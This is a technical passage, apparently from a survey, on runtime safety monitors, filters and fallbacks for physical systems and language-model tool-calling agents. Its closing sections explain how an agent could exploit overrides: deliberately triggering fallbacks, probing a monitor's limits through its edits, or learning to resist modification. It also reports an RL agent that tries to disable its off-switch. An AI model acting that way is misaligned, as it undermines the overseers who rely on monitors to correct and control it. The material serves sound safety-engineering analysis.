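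3. writes a barrier constraint for each point, so that the path keeps obeying the safety rules, and another for the endpoint, so that the path still ends in a region where the fallback can keep the system safe;
4. sends the closest action to the agent's that satisfies all these constraints.

For the car, the simulated path ends where full braking would stop it, h/2 units before the wall. The constraint for that point matches the one derived from the formula. Hobbs and colleagues found that the formula-based and simulation-based filters behaved similarly in this example.

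*Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes the fallback as a virtual controller that is never applied and is there to show that the system can still reach safety. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) explains that the fallback also handles limits on the action, because its own command obeys those limits and satisfies the constraints, so the filter always has at least one solution.

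That result depends on choosing a suitable gain, k. At the start of the simulated path, the constraint requires the car's speed to be at most k times its distance from the wall, and no command can change either instantly. With k = 1, a car half a unit away at speed 1 violates this constraint, even though full braking would stop it exactly at the wall. Llanes and colleagues describe their fallback as a certificate that may never be used, but the last line of their algorithm still sends the fallback's action if the program is infeasible.

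They tested the filter on two drones whose controller directed both to the same place. The filter kept them a safe distance apart. It calculated a box containing every state the drones might reach under the fallback, assuming bounded disturbances, rather than simulating a single path. This took less than five milliseconds, fast enough to update the commands 100 times a second.

Gacsi and colleagues applied the method in simulation to a car braking with its left and right wheels on different surfaces, such as dry road and ice. Braking as hard as possible on both sides can spin the car, while braking equally on both sides wastes grip on the dry side and lengthens the stop. Their filter lets the car turn and slide within set limits, so it can brake harder than a system that tries to prevent both. A fallback that just brakes hard would be wrong here, so the researchers developed a step-by-step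 method for constructing a fallback and a region it can keep the car inside.

The main drawback is that the constraints depend on what the fallback could do, even though the agent stays in control. If an agent is about to steer round an obstacle and the fallback can only brake, the filter may slow the car although the agent's plan was safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify this dependence as one reason that both switches and edits that rely on a fallback are more cautious than necessary. As with the switch, the simulation also depends on an accurate model, and Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, warn that model errors can invalidate the guarantee.

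### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new path to safety at each step instead of using a fixed fallback. It lets the agent's action through if a workable backup path exists afterwards, and otherwise adjusts the action as little as possible (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). The filter plans a sequence of actions that obeys the rules throughout and ends in a region where the system can safely remain, with a first action as close as possible to the agent's. It sends only that first action and then plans again.

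Like the black-box Simplex design, a predictive filter keeps a safe plan ready, but it can also adjust the agent's action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. In the car's run with ten checks a second, the switch brakes at full strength at 1.3 seconds. A predictive filter would brake at 53% for the next tenth of a second, which is enough as long as full braking follows.

As in black-box Simplex, the filter can always fall back on the rest of its last safe plan, provided that the model is accurate and the final region is safe. Gurriet describes the computation required as a major drawback of planning while the system runs. Constraints built from a fallback's path need less computation, since the filter simulates one known manoeuvre and optimises only the next action.

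### Getting stuck

A filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose an agent steers a robot straight towards a goal, but a round pillar is in the way. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar, and the rest usually carries the robot round the side. But if the robot, the centre of the pillar and the goal are exactly in line, the whole command points into the pillar, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops.

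Mestres and colleagues studied the stopping points that a filter creates for agents that would otherwise reach their goal from anywhere. They prove that these points occur only on the edge of the safe set. They also show that the points' locations do not depend on the choice of h or the gain k, so retuning k cannot remove them.

A robot stopped behind the round pillar needs only a slight sideways push to get moving again. Other stopping points are stable, so the robot drifts back after a small push, and nearby routes end at the same place. Mestres and colleagues constructed a non-convex obstacle that has stable stopping points with any agent controller that would reach the goal without the filter. They also found filtered systems that circled forever or moved further and further away. For systems with two state variables, they showed that suitable filter settings can rule out the circling.

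A robot stuck behind a pillar isn't breaking any safety rule, so the filter won't change what it is doing. Designers need a separate way to detect that the robot has stopped making progress, and a planner that can choose a route around the obstacle.

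## Editing or replacing text and tool calls

An edit filter for a car can search for the closest safe action because the car's commands are numbers, and close numbers usually have similar effects. The car follows nearly the same path at a steering angle of 10 degrees as at 12. Language-model agents act by writing text and by making *tool calls*, which are structured requests to other software, for example to send an email or transfer money. A tiny edit to either can completely change its effect. An extra zero turns a payment of 500 into 5,000. One wrong letter in an address can send a confidential email to a stranger. If a program deletes files when `age > 30`, changing `>` to `<` makes it keep the old files and delete the new ones.

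Conversely, someone can reword every sentence of an email without changing what it tells the recipient, so counting changed characters is a poor measure of how much a monitor has interfered. For payments, the amount of money is a better measure, but emails and code have no equally obvious one. Checking the format doesn't solve the problem either. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that software can force an agent to produce well-formed tool calls, but those calls can still use the wrong tool or contain the wrong argument.

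Some edits to tool calls work well. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that replaces a sensitive identifier in a call with a token, so the tool receives a reference instead of the raw value. In the billing example, replacing the administrator role with a read-only one would be a similar edit. In both cases, the designer can work out beforehand which replacement does the same job with less risk, so the monitor doesn't have to search for the nearest acceptable text.

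### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Long before language-model agents existed, computer scientists studied how to override discrete actions, which they called *runtime enforcement*. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed *execution monitors*, which watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way.

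Schneider showed that execution monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Any sequence of actions that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and no later action can repair it. An example is "No more than 1,000 leaves the account in a day." "Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because the service might still arrive however long a customer has waited.

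One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message.

Such a policy is usually meant to stop messages from leaking secrets, but no execution monitor can enforce exactly that. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only what the program actually does. Designers therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check, so the monitor also blocks harmless messages. A better monitor of the same kind would still have this limitation.

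### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied more powerful monitors called *edit automata*. An edit automaton can suppress an action or insert one of its own, and by doing both it can replace one action with another. Ligatti and colleagues judge such monitors by two conditions:

- *Soundness*: the actions that take effect always obey the policy.
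- *Transparency*: if the program's own actions already obey the policy, the monitor preserves their meaning.

An edit automaton can enforce some policies that are not safety properties by holding actions back. Suppose a policy requires every purchase to include both a payment and a delivery. The monitor can hold the payment, let the program continue as if it had gone through, and release both actions once the program attempts the delivery. Databases similarly save either all the changes in a transaction or none. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for a broad class of policies, roughly those under which a compliant program keeps returning to a point where its actions so far satisfy the policy.

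The technique fails when the program needs a real result before it can continue. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* calls this ability to hold actions back unrealistic and notes that later research dropped it. Language-model agents make the problem worse because they often read the result of one tool call before choosing the next.

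Some events are also outside the monitor's control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can stop an agent's payment, but it cannot stop a customer's email from arriving or the day from ending.

Edits also make it harder to combine monitors. Schneider points out that several execution monitors running together enforce all of their policies at once, because stopping a program cannot break a safety property. But an edit that satisfies one policy can violate another. For example, if one monitor reduces an invoice payment to fit a spending limit, it breaks another monitor's rule against part-payment. Designers therefore need to check the edited action against every rule again.

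### Two sound monitors can repair the same mistake differently

Transparency protects compliant behaviour but doesn't specify how a monitor should repair a violation. Soundness requires only that the result obey the policy, so a monitor could satisfy it by discarding everything after the first mistake.

Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found this gap in an example from an earlier paper by Ligatti's team, in which customers in a market must pay for the apples they take. The earlier paper contained a hand-drawn edit automaton for this policy and a general method for constructing one. Bielova and Massacci used the method to construct a second automaton and compared it with the hand-drawn one. When a customer paid for one apple and took it, both automata allowed the purchase.

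In the next example, a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two. The hand-drawn automaton warns about the first apple and allows the purchase of the other two. The constructed automaton lets nothing through, because it outputs only the longest valid beginning of the sequence and the first step is already invalid.

Bielova and Massacci proposed an answer four years later in *Iterative enforcement by suppression* (2012), which treats behaviour as a series of repeated iterations and has the monitor remove only the bad ones. In the market example, the monitor could drop the unpaid apple and keep the later purchase. If an agent is paying ten invoices and one breaks a rule, the other nine can go through. This suits tasks whose parts are independent. It would work badly for a trip, where removing a forbidden flight could leave the user with a hotel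 booking in a city they cannot reach.

*Shield synthesis* takes another approach, which is to limit how far the monitor departs from the original output. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, developed it for hardware that must produce an output at every time step, so their monitor, called a shield, can neither stop the system nor wait. Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

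1. The two roads must never both have a green light.
2. If an emergency vehicle is approaching, both lights must be red.
3. Green may not pass from one road to the other without both lights being red in between.

Suppose the farm road has a green light, no emergency vehicle is near, and a faulty controller turns both lights green. The smallest correction is to turn the highway light back to red. Turning both lights red would also obey the rules but would change two lights instead of one.

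The smaller correction can force the shield to intervene again at the next step. If the controller meant to turn both lights red, it may next give the highway a green light, which is legal after two red lights but not straight after a green light on the farm road. A shield that may change the output only at the moment of the violation must therefore choose two red lights. Because the closest acceptable action now may lead to more interference later, a designer has to measure closeness over a sequence of actions.

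Bloem and colleagues let the shield change the output for at most k steps in a row after a violation. Their software looks for a shield that can keep to this limit whatever the controller and its surroundings do, starting with k = 1 and raising k if no such shield exists. For the traffic lights, it found one with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. With a larger k, a second violation during the recovery puts the shield into a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

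Designers can choose how to measure both the violation and the correction. That makes the method flexible, but they still have to decide how different two emails or two code changes are.

### When actions cannot be undone

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a monitor can enforce on agents whose actions are irreversible. The monitor must allow, block or replace each proposed action before it takes effect. Transparency is stricter here than for edit automata. As long as the agent's actions comply, the monitor must let each one through unchanged as soon as the agent proposes it, so it cannot delay any of them.

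Ray proves that, under these conditions, a monitor can be both sound and transparent only if the policy is a safety property and the monitor can work out from the actions so far whether the next one would violate the policy. The theorem assumes correct answers to any factual questions in the policy. A monitor can enforce a spending cap with only a running total and a reliable clock, but to enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it must rely on a judge that can make mistakes.

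Consider the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor has to decide at once:

- If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed next, so it is not transparent.
- If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm. The money has gone and the policy is broken, so the monitor is not sound.

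An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this monitor cannot. Replacing the payment doesn't help either, because a different action would interfere with the compliant agent and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible. Ray therefore finds that the power to substitute actions does not enlarge the set of policies a monitor can enforce.

The same reasoning applies to any policy that is not a safety property. The monitor has to allow each step that could still be part of a compliant sequence, and an agent can take such steps forever without complying. In practice, the solution is often to change the policy. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking unconfirmed payments.

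Substitution can still reduce the loss from a monitor's false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 10% of compliant actions. If each wrongful block counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per compliant action is 0.1. If the monitor can always find a replacement that obeys the policy and has a loss of at most 0.3, the average falls to 0.03 or less. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags an email as containing personal data could save it as a draft instead of discarding it, and the user could send it later.

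Ray also treats asking a person as a substitution, but this assumes that the person always returns an action that obeys the policy. The result therefore doesn't cover people who approve actions by mistake. It also counts only the downside of interfering with compliant actions, so it doesn't show which response is best when the agent has proposed a violation.

### A payment that exceeds the daily cap

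Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to 1,000 a day. The agent has already spent 800 and now proposes a payment of 500, which would bring the total to 1,300. The monitor could block the payment, cut it to the 200 that remains, or switch to a fallback that asks the user what to do. The result depends on what the payment is for:

| Response | Sent now | Day's total | If it is a deposit due in full | If it is a credit card repayment |
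|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 800 | unpaid, with the money still in the account | debt unchanged |
| Minimal edit | 200 | 1,000 | still unpaid, with 200 to recover | debt falls by 200 |
| Ask the user | 0 until the user replies | 800 until the user replies | user can raise the cap or pay another way | user can choose the amount |

All three responses are sound, because the total never exceeds 1,000 without the user's permission. Transparency doesn't help choose between them, because the original payment broke the rule. The payment of 200 is closest in amount to what the agent proposed.

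For the deposit, it is also the worst of the three. If the landlord will hold the flat only for the full 500, the part-payment does not secure it, and the user has to ask for the money back. The part-payment also uses up the rest of the day's allowance, so the monitor will block a later payment of 50 for medicine that it would have allowed if it had blocked the deposit.

The damage can continue the next day. If the agent still sees the deposit as unpaid, it may try to pay the full 500 again once the cap has reset. The monitor allows it, and the landlord has now received 700 for a deposit of 500, even though the agent stayed within the cap on both days. If the monitor had blocked the first attempt, the same retry would have paid exactly 500. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* makes the same point more generally, warning that after a failure, software must account for what earlier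 tool calls have already done, because a retry may repeat them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a design in which the monitor returns the edited action to the agent as if it had been the original. This is harmless when the edit replaces an identifier with a token. But in the payment example, an agent that sees a successful payment and doesn't check the amount may tell the user that the deposit is settled. A monitor that edits payments should therefore report to the agent both the amount requested and the amount sent.

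Part-payment is much better for a credit card debt, where every unit paid reduces the balance, and it is also reasonable for topping up a prepaid electricity meter. The edit works when the benefit is roughly proportional to how much of the action is carried out, but not when the action is useful only as a whole. The cap does not indicate which case applies, so designers have to specify it, for example by permitting edits only for listed kinds of payment and blocking or asking about the rest.

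Asking the user is often the best choice, but it helps only if the user replies in time. If the deposit is due at midnight and the user is asleep, asking has the same result as blocking.

### When doing nothing is a safe default

In Ray's model, a block has no external effect, so it cannot violate a safety property that the agent's actions have obeyed so far. The monitor can therefore always block safely. Ray notes that the model leaves out the side effects of a block, such as the delay it causes, what the agent remembers about it and whether the agent tries again.

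Doing nothing can break a rule that sets a deadline. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, because the violation is permanent once the time has passed, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, since the clock keeps running. Stopping would work if the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds. Likewise, a monitor that blocks an insurance payment on the day the policy expires enforces the spending cap but leaves the user uninsured.

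Inaction is also unsafe when the system is already in trouble. *SiLR* (2026), which considers agents that run infrastructure such as power grids, notes that a system may start outside its limits and need several actions to recover. Suppose a power line is overloaded and the agent must reduce the output of three generators one after another. Because the line would still be overloaded after the first reduction, a monitor that accepts only actions that lead directly to a state within the limits would block that reduction and leave the grid in danger.

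Blocking is riskier for a moving car than for most software, but software can also be in a dangerous state between two actions. If an agent has taken an old server offline and the monitor blocks the command that starts the new one, the service stays down.

Like Claude Code's monitor, *Soteria* (2026) leaves the agent to find another way forward after a block. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives each rule a severity level. Breaking the most serious rules ends the run at once, while breaking a less serious one returns an error that the agent can use to correct itself. At one level, the monitor blocks the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it exactly, so this level suits only rules the designer is willing to see broken.

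Blocking is therefore a safe default when the agent has kept the rules so far, no deadline requires action, and the system can safely stay as it is. Designers can make the last condition true more often by having the monitor check a multi-step change before it starts. The monitor would let the agent take the old server offline only if a tested script could bring it back, as a Simplex monitor does with a physical system.

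## Measuring how much each design interferes

A developer who wants the least intrusive monitor has to decide what to count. One monitor may step in constantly and barely change the agent's commands, while another steps in once and keeps control for a minute. Researchers use at least five measures of conservatism, and these can rank the same two designs in opposite orders:

- *Frequency and duration*: how many actions the monitor changes, and how long it stays in control.
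- *Size of the change*: how far the action carried out is from the one the agent proposed. Hobbs and colleagues mention two versions, the distance at one moment and the deviation added up over time.
- *Timing*: how long before the last safe moment the monitor acts. The F-16's 1.5-second nuisance criterion is a measure of this kind.
- *Permitted region*: how much of what is really safe the monitor allows.
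- *Lost task performance*: how much worse the agent does its job with the monitor in place.

### How the measures can mislead

The frequency of interventions is the easiest measure to record, but it can include changes unrelated to safety. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports how often a drone's acceleration differed from its controller's command. This figure includes moments when the controller commanded more acceleration than the limits allowed, which the drone would not have reached even without a monitor.

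A monitor can also be active almost all the time and still improve the result. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a pilot shares control with an automatic assistant that develops faults. The filter was active 67% to 100% of the time in the four fault scenarios, yet the tracking error stayed within 14% of what the pilot achieved alone. In the most dramatic case, where the assistant reacted far too strongly, the error rose by 77% without the filter but fell to 13% below the pilot's own with it. Most of that intervention was presumably needed, so the amount of intervention is a poor measure of conservatism. To measure conservatism, a developer has to look at what the monitor does to safe actions.

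*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures interference by fixing the share of hazardous actions that a filter accepts and then counting the safe actions it refuses. Otherwise, a filter could look unobtrusive because it let more hazards through. When filters accepted 2% of hazardous actions, one using a world model's general representation of the scene typically refused 26% to 34% of safe actions, while one using a representation designed for safety refused 14% to 18%.

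The reverse approach is to hold interference fixed and compare safety. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) pairs adaptive and static filters for adaptive cruise control only if they intervene almost equally often and make corrections of similar size. The study excluded the eight of 48 possible pairs that failed this test.

The size of a correction matters most when the agent is a person who can feel it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) tested two filters on human drivers in a motorsport study. One was a last-resort filter, and the other was designed to preserve the driver's sense of control. The second made much smaller changes, averaging 0.184 on the study's scale, and fewer large ones, a difference that counting interventions alone would have missed.

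### "Minimal" describes one step

The car approaching a wall shows how the measures diverge. Here are the switch and the gentler edit filter (k = 1) from the earlier runs, over the first four seconds:

| Measure | Switch | Edit with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First change to the agent's command | 1.32 s | 0.66 s |
| Time spent overriding | 2.68 s | 3.34 s |
| Largest change in acceleration | 2.00 | 1.45 |
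| Change added up over time | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| Squared change added up over time | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Distance from the wall after 2 s | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The switch is less intrusive when measured by timing and duration, and it lets the car make faster progress. The edit is less intrusive when measured by the size of its largest change or by the squared total, which gives large changes extra weight.

The plain totals are almost equal because each monitor must take away about 4 units of speed. At full throttle the car would reach a speed of 4 after four seconds, but with either monitor it is stopped or nearly stopped by then. The monitors differ only in how they spread this reduction over time.

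A minimal edit is the smallest change only for the current step, and as with the traffic lights, it can lead to more interference later. For example, if a drone is heading for an obstacle, a slight turn now might avoid several larger corrections later, but an ordinary filter won't turn the drone while the current command is still acceptable.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, built a filter that accounts for later corrections. They trained a neural network to estimate the total correction still to come from any state. At each step the filter weighs the immediate change against this estimate, so it may adjust a command that is safe for now. In simulated flights around two obstacles, it cut the total squared correction by about 50% on average over 100 starting points. The barrier constraint still applies at every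 step, so a bad estimate can make the filter more intrusive but not unsafe. But the estimate is specific to one fixed controller, and a developer who changed the agent would probably have to retrain the network.

### Four filters for docking a spacecraft

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) compares two switches and two edit filters on the same task. One spacecraft approaches another from 9.85 km away, under a controller that ignores the safety rules. The rules limit its speed along each axis to 10 metres per second. They also set an overall speed limit that falls as it gets closer, from about 4.3 metres per second at 1 km towards 0.2 at docking.

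One switch and one edit filter used a formula for the safe set. The other two simulated a fallback that steers the spacecraft into a parking orbit, where it can circle the target without using fuel. All four kept the spacecraft within the limits:

| Filter | Safety test | Behaviour near the limits | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | formula | follows the limit | 1.00 |
| Edit | formula | slows earlier and never reaches the limit | 3.25 |
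| Switch | simulated fallback | chatters between agent and fallback | 11.31 |
| Edit | simulated fallback | looks identical to the other edit | 13.33 |

The computing times are averages over 100 simulations. An edit takes over three times as long as a switch when the monitor uses a formula, but only 18% longer when the monitor has to simulate the fallback, because the simulation takes much longer than the editing itself.

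Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a formula wherever engineers can find one. They recommend switches when computing power is scarce or a simulation has to run faster than real time. They prefer edits for physical tests and operational use, if the computer is fast enough, because edits interfere less with the agent and handle several constraints better.

The evidence for the last recommendation is weaker than the evidence on speed, because the study measured computing time, but its case for less interference is based on the plotted paths and the way the filters work. The two switches also had different fallbacks. The one that chattered steered the spacecraft toward a parking orbit, while the smooth one calculated the command that would put the spacecraft exactly on the limit, which is close to an edit. The chattering may therefore come from a fallback whose aim is far from the agent's,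 and a gentler fallback might have avoided it.

The spacecraft problem was also easier than the car problem, because the thrusters are strong enough to keep the spacecraft within the limits whenever it starts within them. The constraint set and the safe set are therefore the same. The monitors simulated the fallback for only five seconds at a time. A system that has to look further ahead would need more computation for simulation than you would expect from these ratios.

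### Keeping a drone inside a fence

De la Barcena's undergraduate thesis, *Ensuring Quadrotor Safety Through Geofencing with Run Time Assurance* (2023), compared a Simplex switch with an edit filter on simulated quadrotors. Each had to keep the drone inside an invisible cube, or *geofence*, using a separate barrier function for each of the three directions. The thesis used several missions, which is sensible because a monitor may never trigger on a mission in the middle of the cube but trigger constantly on one near the walls.

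A geofence also makes the permitted region easy to measure, because observers can see the space a drone never uses. In outdoor flights for *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a pilot tried to fly through a virtual barrier 40 metres from the starting point. The filter stopped the drone 1.7 metres short of the barrier, so the pilot lost about 4% of the distance. The filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, and the pilot never lost control completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a similar blended filter stopped a quadrotor travelling at over 100 km/h before it crossed the fence.

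A filter hurts performance when it keeps the agent out of safe space that the task requires. In a simulation for *Forward Invariance in Trajectory Spaces for Safety-critical Control* (2024), a drone had to follow a circle inside a rectangular fence. A barrier-function filter kept the drone well away from the edges, so it followed the circle poorly. A filter that planned 20 steps ahead stayed within the same limits and followed the circle about as well as a full predictive controller. The comparison comes from a paper promoting the planning filter, and a higher gain might have helped the barrier filter, since gain determines how early an edit begins.

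### Masking, replacement and projection

Monitors are also useful during *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error and would otherwise try dangerous actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to prevent this:

- *Replacement* discards an unsafe action and substitutes a safe one, as a switch does.
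- *Projection* substitutes the closest safe action, so it is a minimal edit.
- *Masking* offers the agent only safe actions, which leaves nothing to override.

The researchers trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor steady. They used five learning algorithms, ran each ten times, and gave all three methods the same safe set. All three prevented every safety violation during training, while agents without a monitor kept committing them.

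In the main comparison, on the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. One reason is that projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of what is allowed, which tends to leave the system fewer safe options at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with very few. Small numerical errors also sometimes made the projection problem infeasible. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a developer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on.

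This is good evidence that the smallest change at each step can produce more interference overall, but it only indirectly supports a Simplex switch, because the replacement in the main comparison was a random safe action, not a verified fallback. A fallback combined with a penalty for triggering the monitor was also among the best methods. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near the middle of the safe set, so an override that pushes it inwards also helps with the task. Such an override would not help a delivery drone whose shortest route runs close to a building.

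The benchmark's intervention rate for masking is not comparable with its rates for replacement and projection. For replacement and projection, the rate is the share of steps on which the monitor changed the action. For masking, it is based on the size of the set of permitted actions.

Later studies have revised some of these findings. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking. A switch with a formula for the safe set worked best for training. The researchers think this is because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more, whereas edits steer the agent away from the edge of the safe set, so it sees many similar situations.

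They also found that some agents came to depend on the monitor. In one set of two-dimensional docking runs, agents trained with a switch succeeded 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. A penalty for triggering the monitor made this dependence less common. A developer who measured success only with the monitor on would not notice the problem until the monitor failed.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) tested masking with more flexible shapes for the set of permitted actions. The 2022 version allowed only a box-shaped set, which often excluded safe actions. With the new shapes, masking clearly beat random replacement on two of four tasks and roughly matched it on the other two, both of which involved steadying a quadrotor. The researchers suggest that masking has the advantage when the permitted set is not too small. The set covered 70% of all actions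 in a navigation task where masking won, and 28% and 25% in the quadrotor tasks. The fourth task, a walking robot with a power limit, does not fit this explanation, because masking won by a wide margin with only about 8% of actions permitted.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why projection hampers learning. Many unsafe actions have the same closest safe action, so the agent receives the same reward whether its proposal was slightly or wildly wrong, and it cannot tell which way to improve. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores this information. Across four tasks, such penalties usually helped, though they slightly reduced one algorithm's performance in a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles.

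Projection's poor result in 2022 was therefore partly due to a training problem that developers can reduce. Markgraf and colleagues did not test replacement, so it remains unclear which method would now perform better. If a monitor is added after an agent has finished training, the missing learning signal no longer matters, but it still matters that edits tend to leave a system at the edge of its safe set.

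### What a false alarm costs

All these comparisons assume a monitor that can calculate what is safe. A monitor that judges emails or shell commands will often be wrong, and most of its conservatism may come from false alarms.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% are dangerous. That makes 10 dangerous actions and 9,990 safe ones. If the monitor catches every dangerous action and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it raises about 110 alarms a day, and about 100 of them are false. Here is what those false alarms do under three designs:

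| Response to an alarm | Actions disturbed by false alarms each day |
|---|---|
| Minimal edit | about 100 |
| Switch for one action | about 100 |
| Switch latched for 20 actions | about 2,000 |

False alarms put the latched fallback in control of a fifth of the day's actions. The figure is closer to 1,700 actions if no new alarm can start while the fallback is already in control. The latch causes the extra disturbance, because switching to the fallback for a single action affects no more actions than an edit does. To get the latched design down to 100 disturbed actions, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%.

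The figure of 2,000 also assumes that false alarms are spread through the day. They may instead come in bursts, for example when the agent starts an unfamiliar job and the monitor flags every step. If the same 100 false alarms came in ten runs of ten consecutive actions, each takeover would cover a whole run, and the fallback would control only about 200 actions.

A count of disturbed actions still treats them all as equally harmful. If the fallback does routine work nearly as well as the agent, 20 of its actions may do less harm than one bad edit, such as a part-payment that loses the user a flat. When alarms are evenly spread, the latched switch does less harm overall if the average fallback action does less than a twentieth of the harm of a mistaken edit. A developer can estimate both harms by running the monitor on a log of actions already known to be safe and checking how each override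 would have affected the task.

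## Testing whether an agent can exploit the override

Suppose three cars are approaching the wall, and each car's agent demands full throttle. The first agent has a faulty distance sensor. The second never learned to brake, because the monitor always braked for it during training. The third is trying to make the fallback brake hard in front of a lorry. Each case needs a different test. Ordinary logs will show a sensor fault. To find out whether an agent has come to rely on the monitor, the developer has to run it with the monitor off, in a simulator if necessary. An agent that works against the monitor may behave well in both tests, so the developer also has to look for the worst outcome any agent could cause with the override in place.

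### What the agent still controls

A minimal edit leaves the agent in control of everything the constraints do not cover, which can be a lot. When the agent steers the drone diagonally towards a wall, the edit slows its approach but leaves its speed of 4 metres per second along the wall unchanged. If someone is standing 8 metres along the wall and no constraint covers people, the drone reaches them two seconds later. On a robot with twelve joint motors, one active barrier constraint fixes a single combination of the twelve commands and leaves the agent free to choose the rest.

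A fallback that hovers would have stopped the drone before it reached the person. The agent determines only when the fallback starts and from what state, and the fallback's own rules determine everything after that. In the car example, both depend on the agent's speed when it reaches the edge of the safe set. At speed 4, the fallback starts braking 8 units from the wall, and at speed 1, it starts half a unit away.

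But this protection begins only when the monitor overrides an action. A drone that flies along the wall at 4 metres per second without approaching it satisfies every constraint, so neither design will stop it. Switching to the fallback therefore helps against an unforeseen harm only if the agent also triggers a rule that the monitor enforces. The protection ends when the agent regains control, so it lasts longer with a latch that keeps the fallback in control.

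Edits also reveal more to the agent than blocks or switches do. Suppose an agent doesn't know the limit on a single payment and proposes 500. If the monitor cuts the payment to 180, the agent learns the exact limit. If the monitor blocks the payment or switches to the fallback, the agent learns only that the limit is below 500, and would need about nine attempts to find the exact figure by halving the range. The leak is harmless when the rule is public, as a spending limit usually is. It matters more when the monitor is a classifier whose mistakes an agent could look for.

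### Triggering the fallback on purpose

The weakness of switching to a trusted fallback is that an agent can often trigger the switch at any time by proposing an action the monitor is certain to reject. If the fallback is predictable, the agent can also anticipate what will happen next.

Triggering the fallback on purpose often lets an agent do nothing new. A car's agent can already brake hard in front of a lorry, because full braking satisfies the constraint. Triggering the fallback is useful to the agent when the fallback can do things the agent cannot. Suppose a monitor responds to any attempt to delete customer records by restoring last night's backup. The agent isn't allowed to delete records, but it can propose a deletion to make the fallback erase everything staff entered today. To prevent this, designers have to check the fallback's actions against the same rules as the agent's, from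 every state in which the agent could trigger it.

Latching makes each trigger disrupt more of the agent's work. With a latch of 20 actions, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day needs 500 rejected proposals to keep the fallback in control all day. With minimal edits, the same 500 proposals would affect 5% of the day's actions. An agent could waste the day just as well by idling, but an outsider who plants text in the agent's inputs could use repeated triggers to keep a good agent from acting. Designers can limit repeated triggers by latching the override until a person resets it, but then a single trigger stops the agent's work until the reset.

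### Agents that learn from being overridden

An agent can learn to work around a monitor without being hostile. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what common reinforcement-learning algorithms learn in the long run when something changes their actions. Some ignore the changes completely, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lower their reward.

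Whether an agent learns to resist overrides can depend on the learning algorithm and on which action the developer records. An algorithm called Q-learning values each new situation as if the agent could take its best action there, even if the monitor would override that action. Its estimates therefore leave out the reward lost to later overrides. A related algorithm, SARSA, values a situation by the action that comes next. If the developer records the action the agent chose, SARSA's estimates also leave out the lost reward. If the developer records the action the system carried out, the lost reward lowers the estimated value of the situations that led to the override. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that an agent trained with this version of SARSA tries to disable the off-switch.

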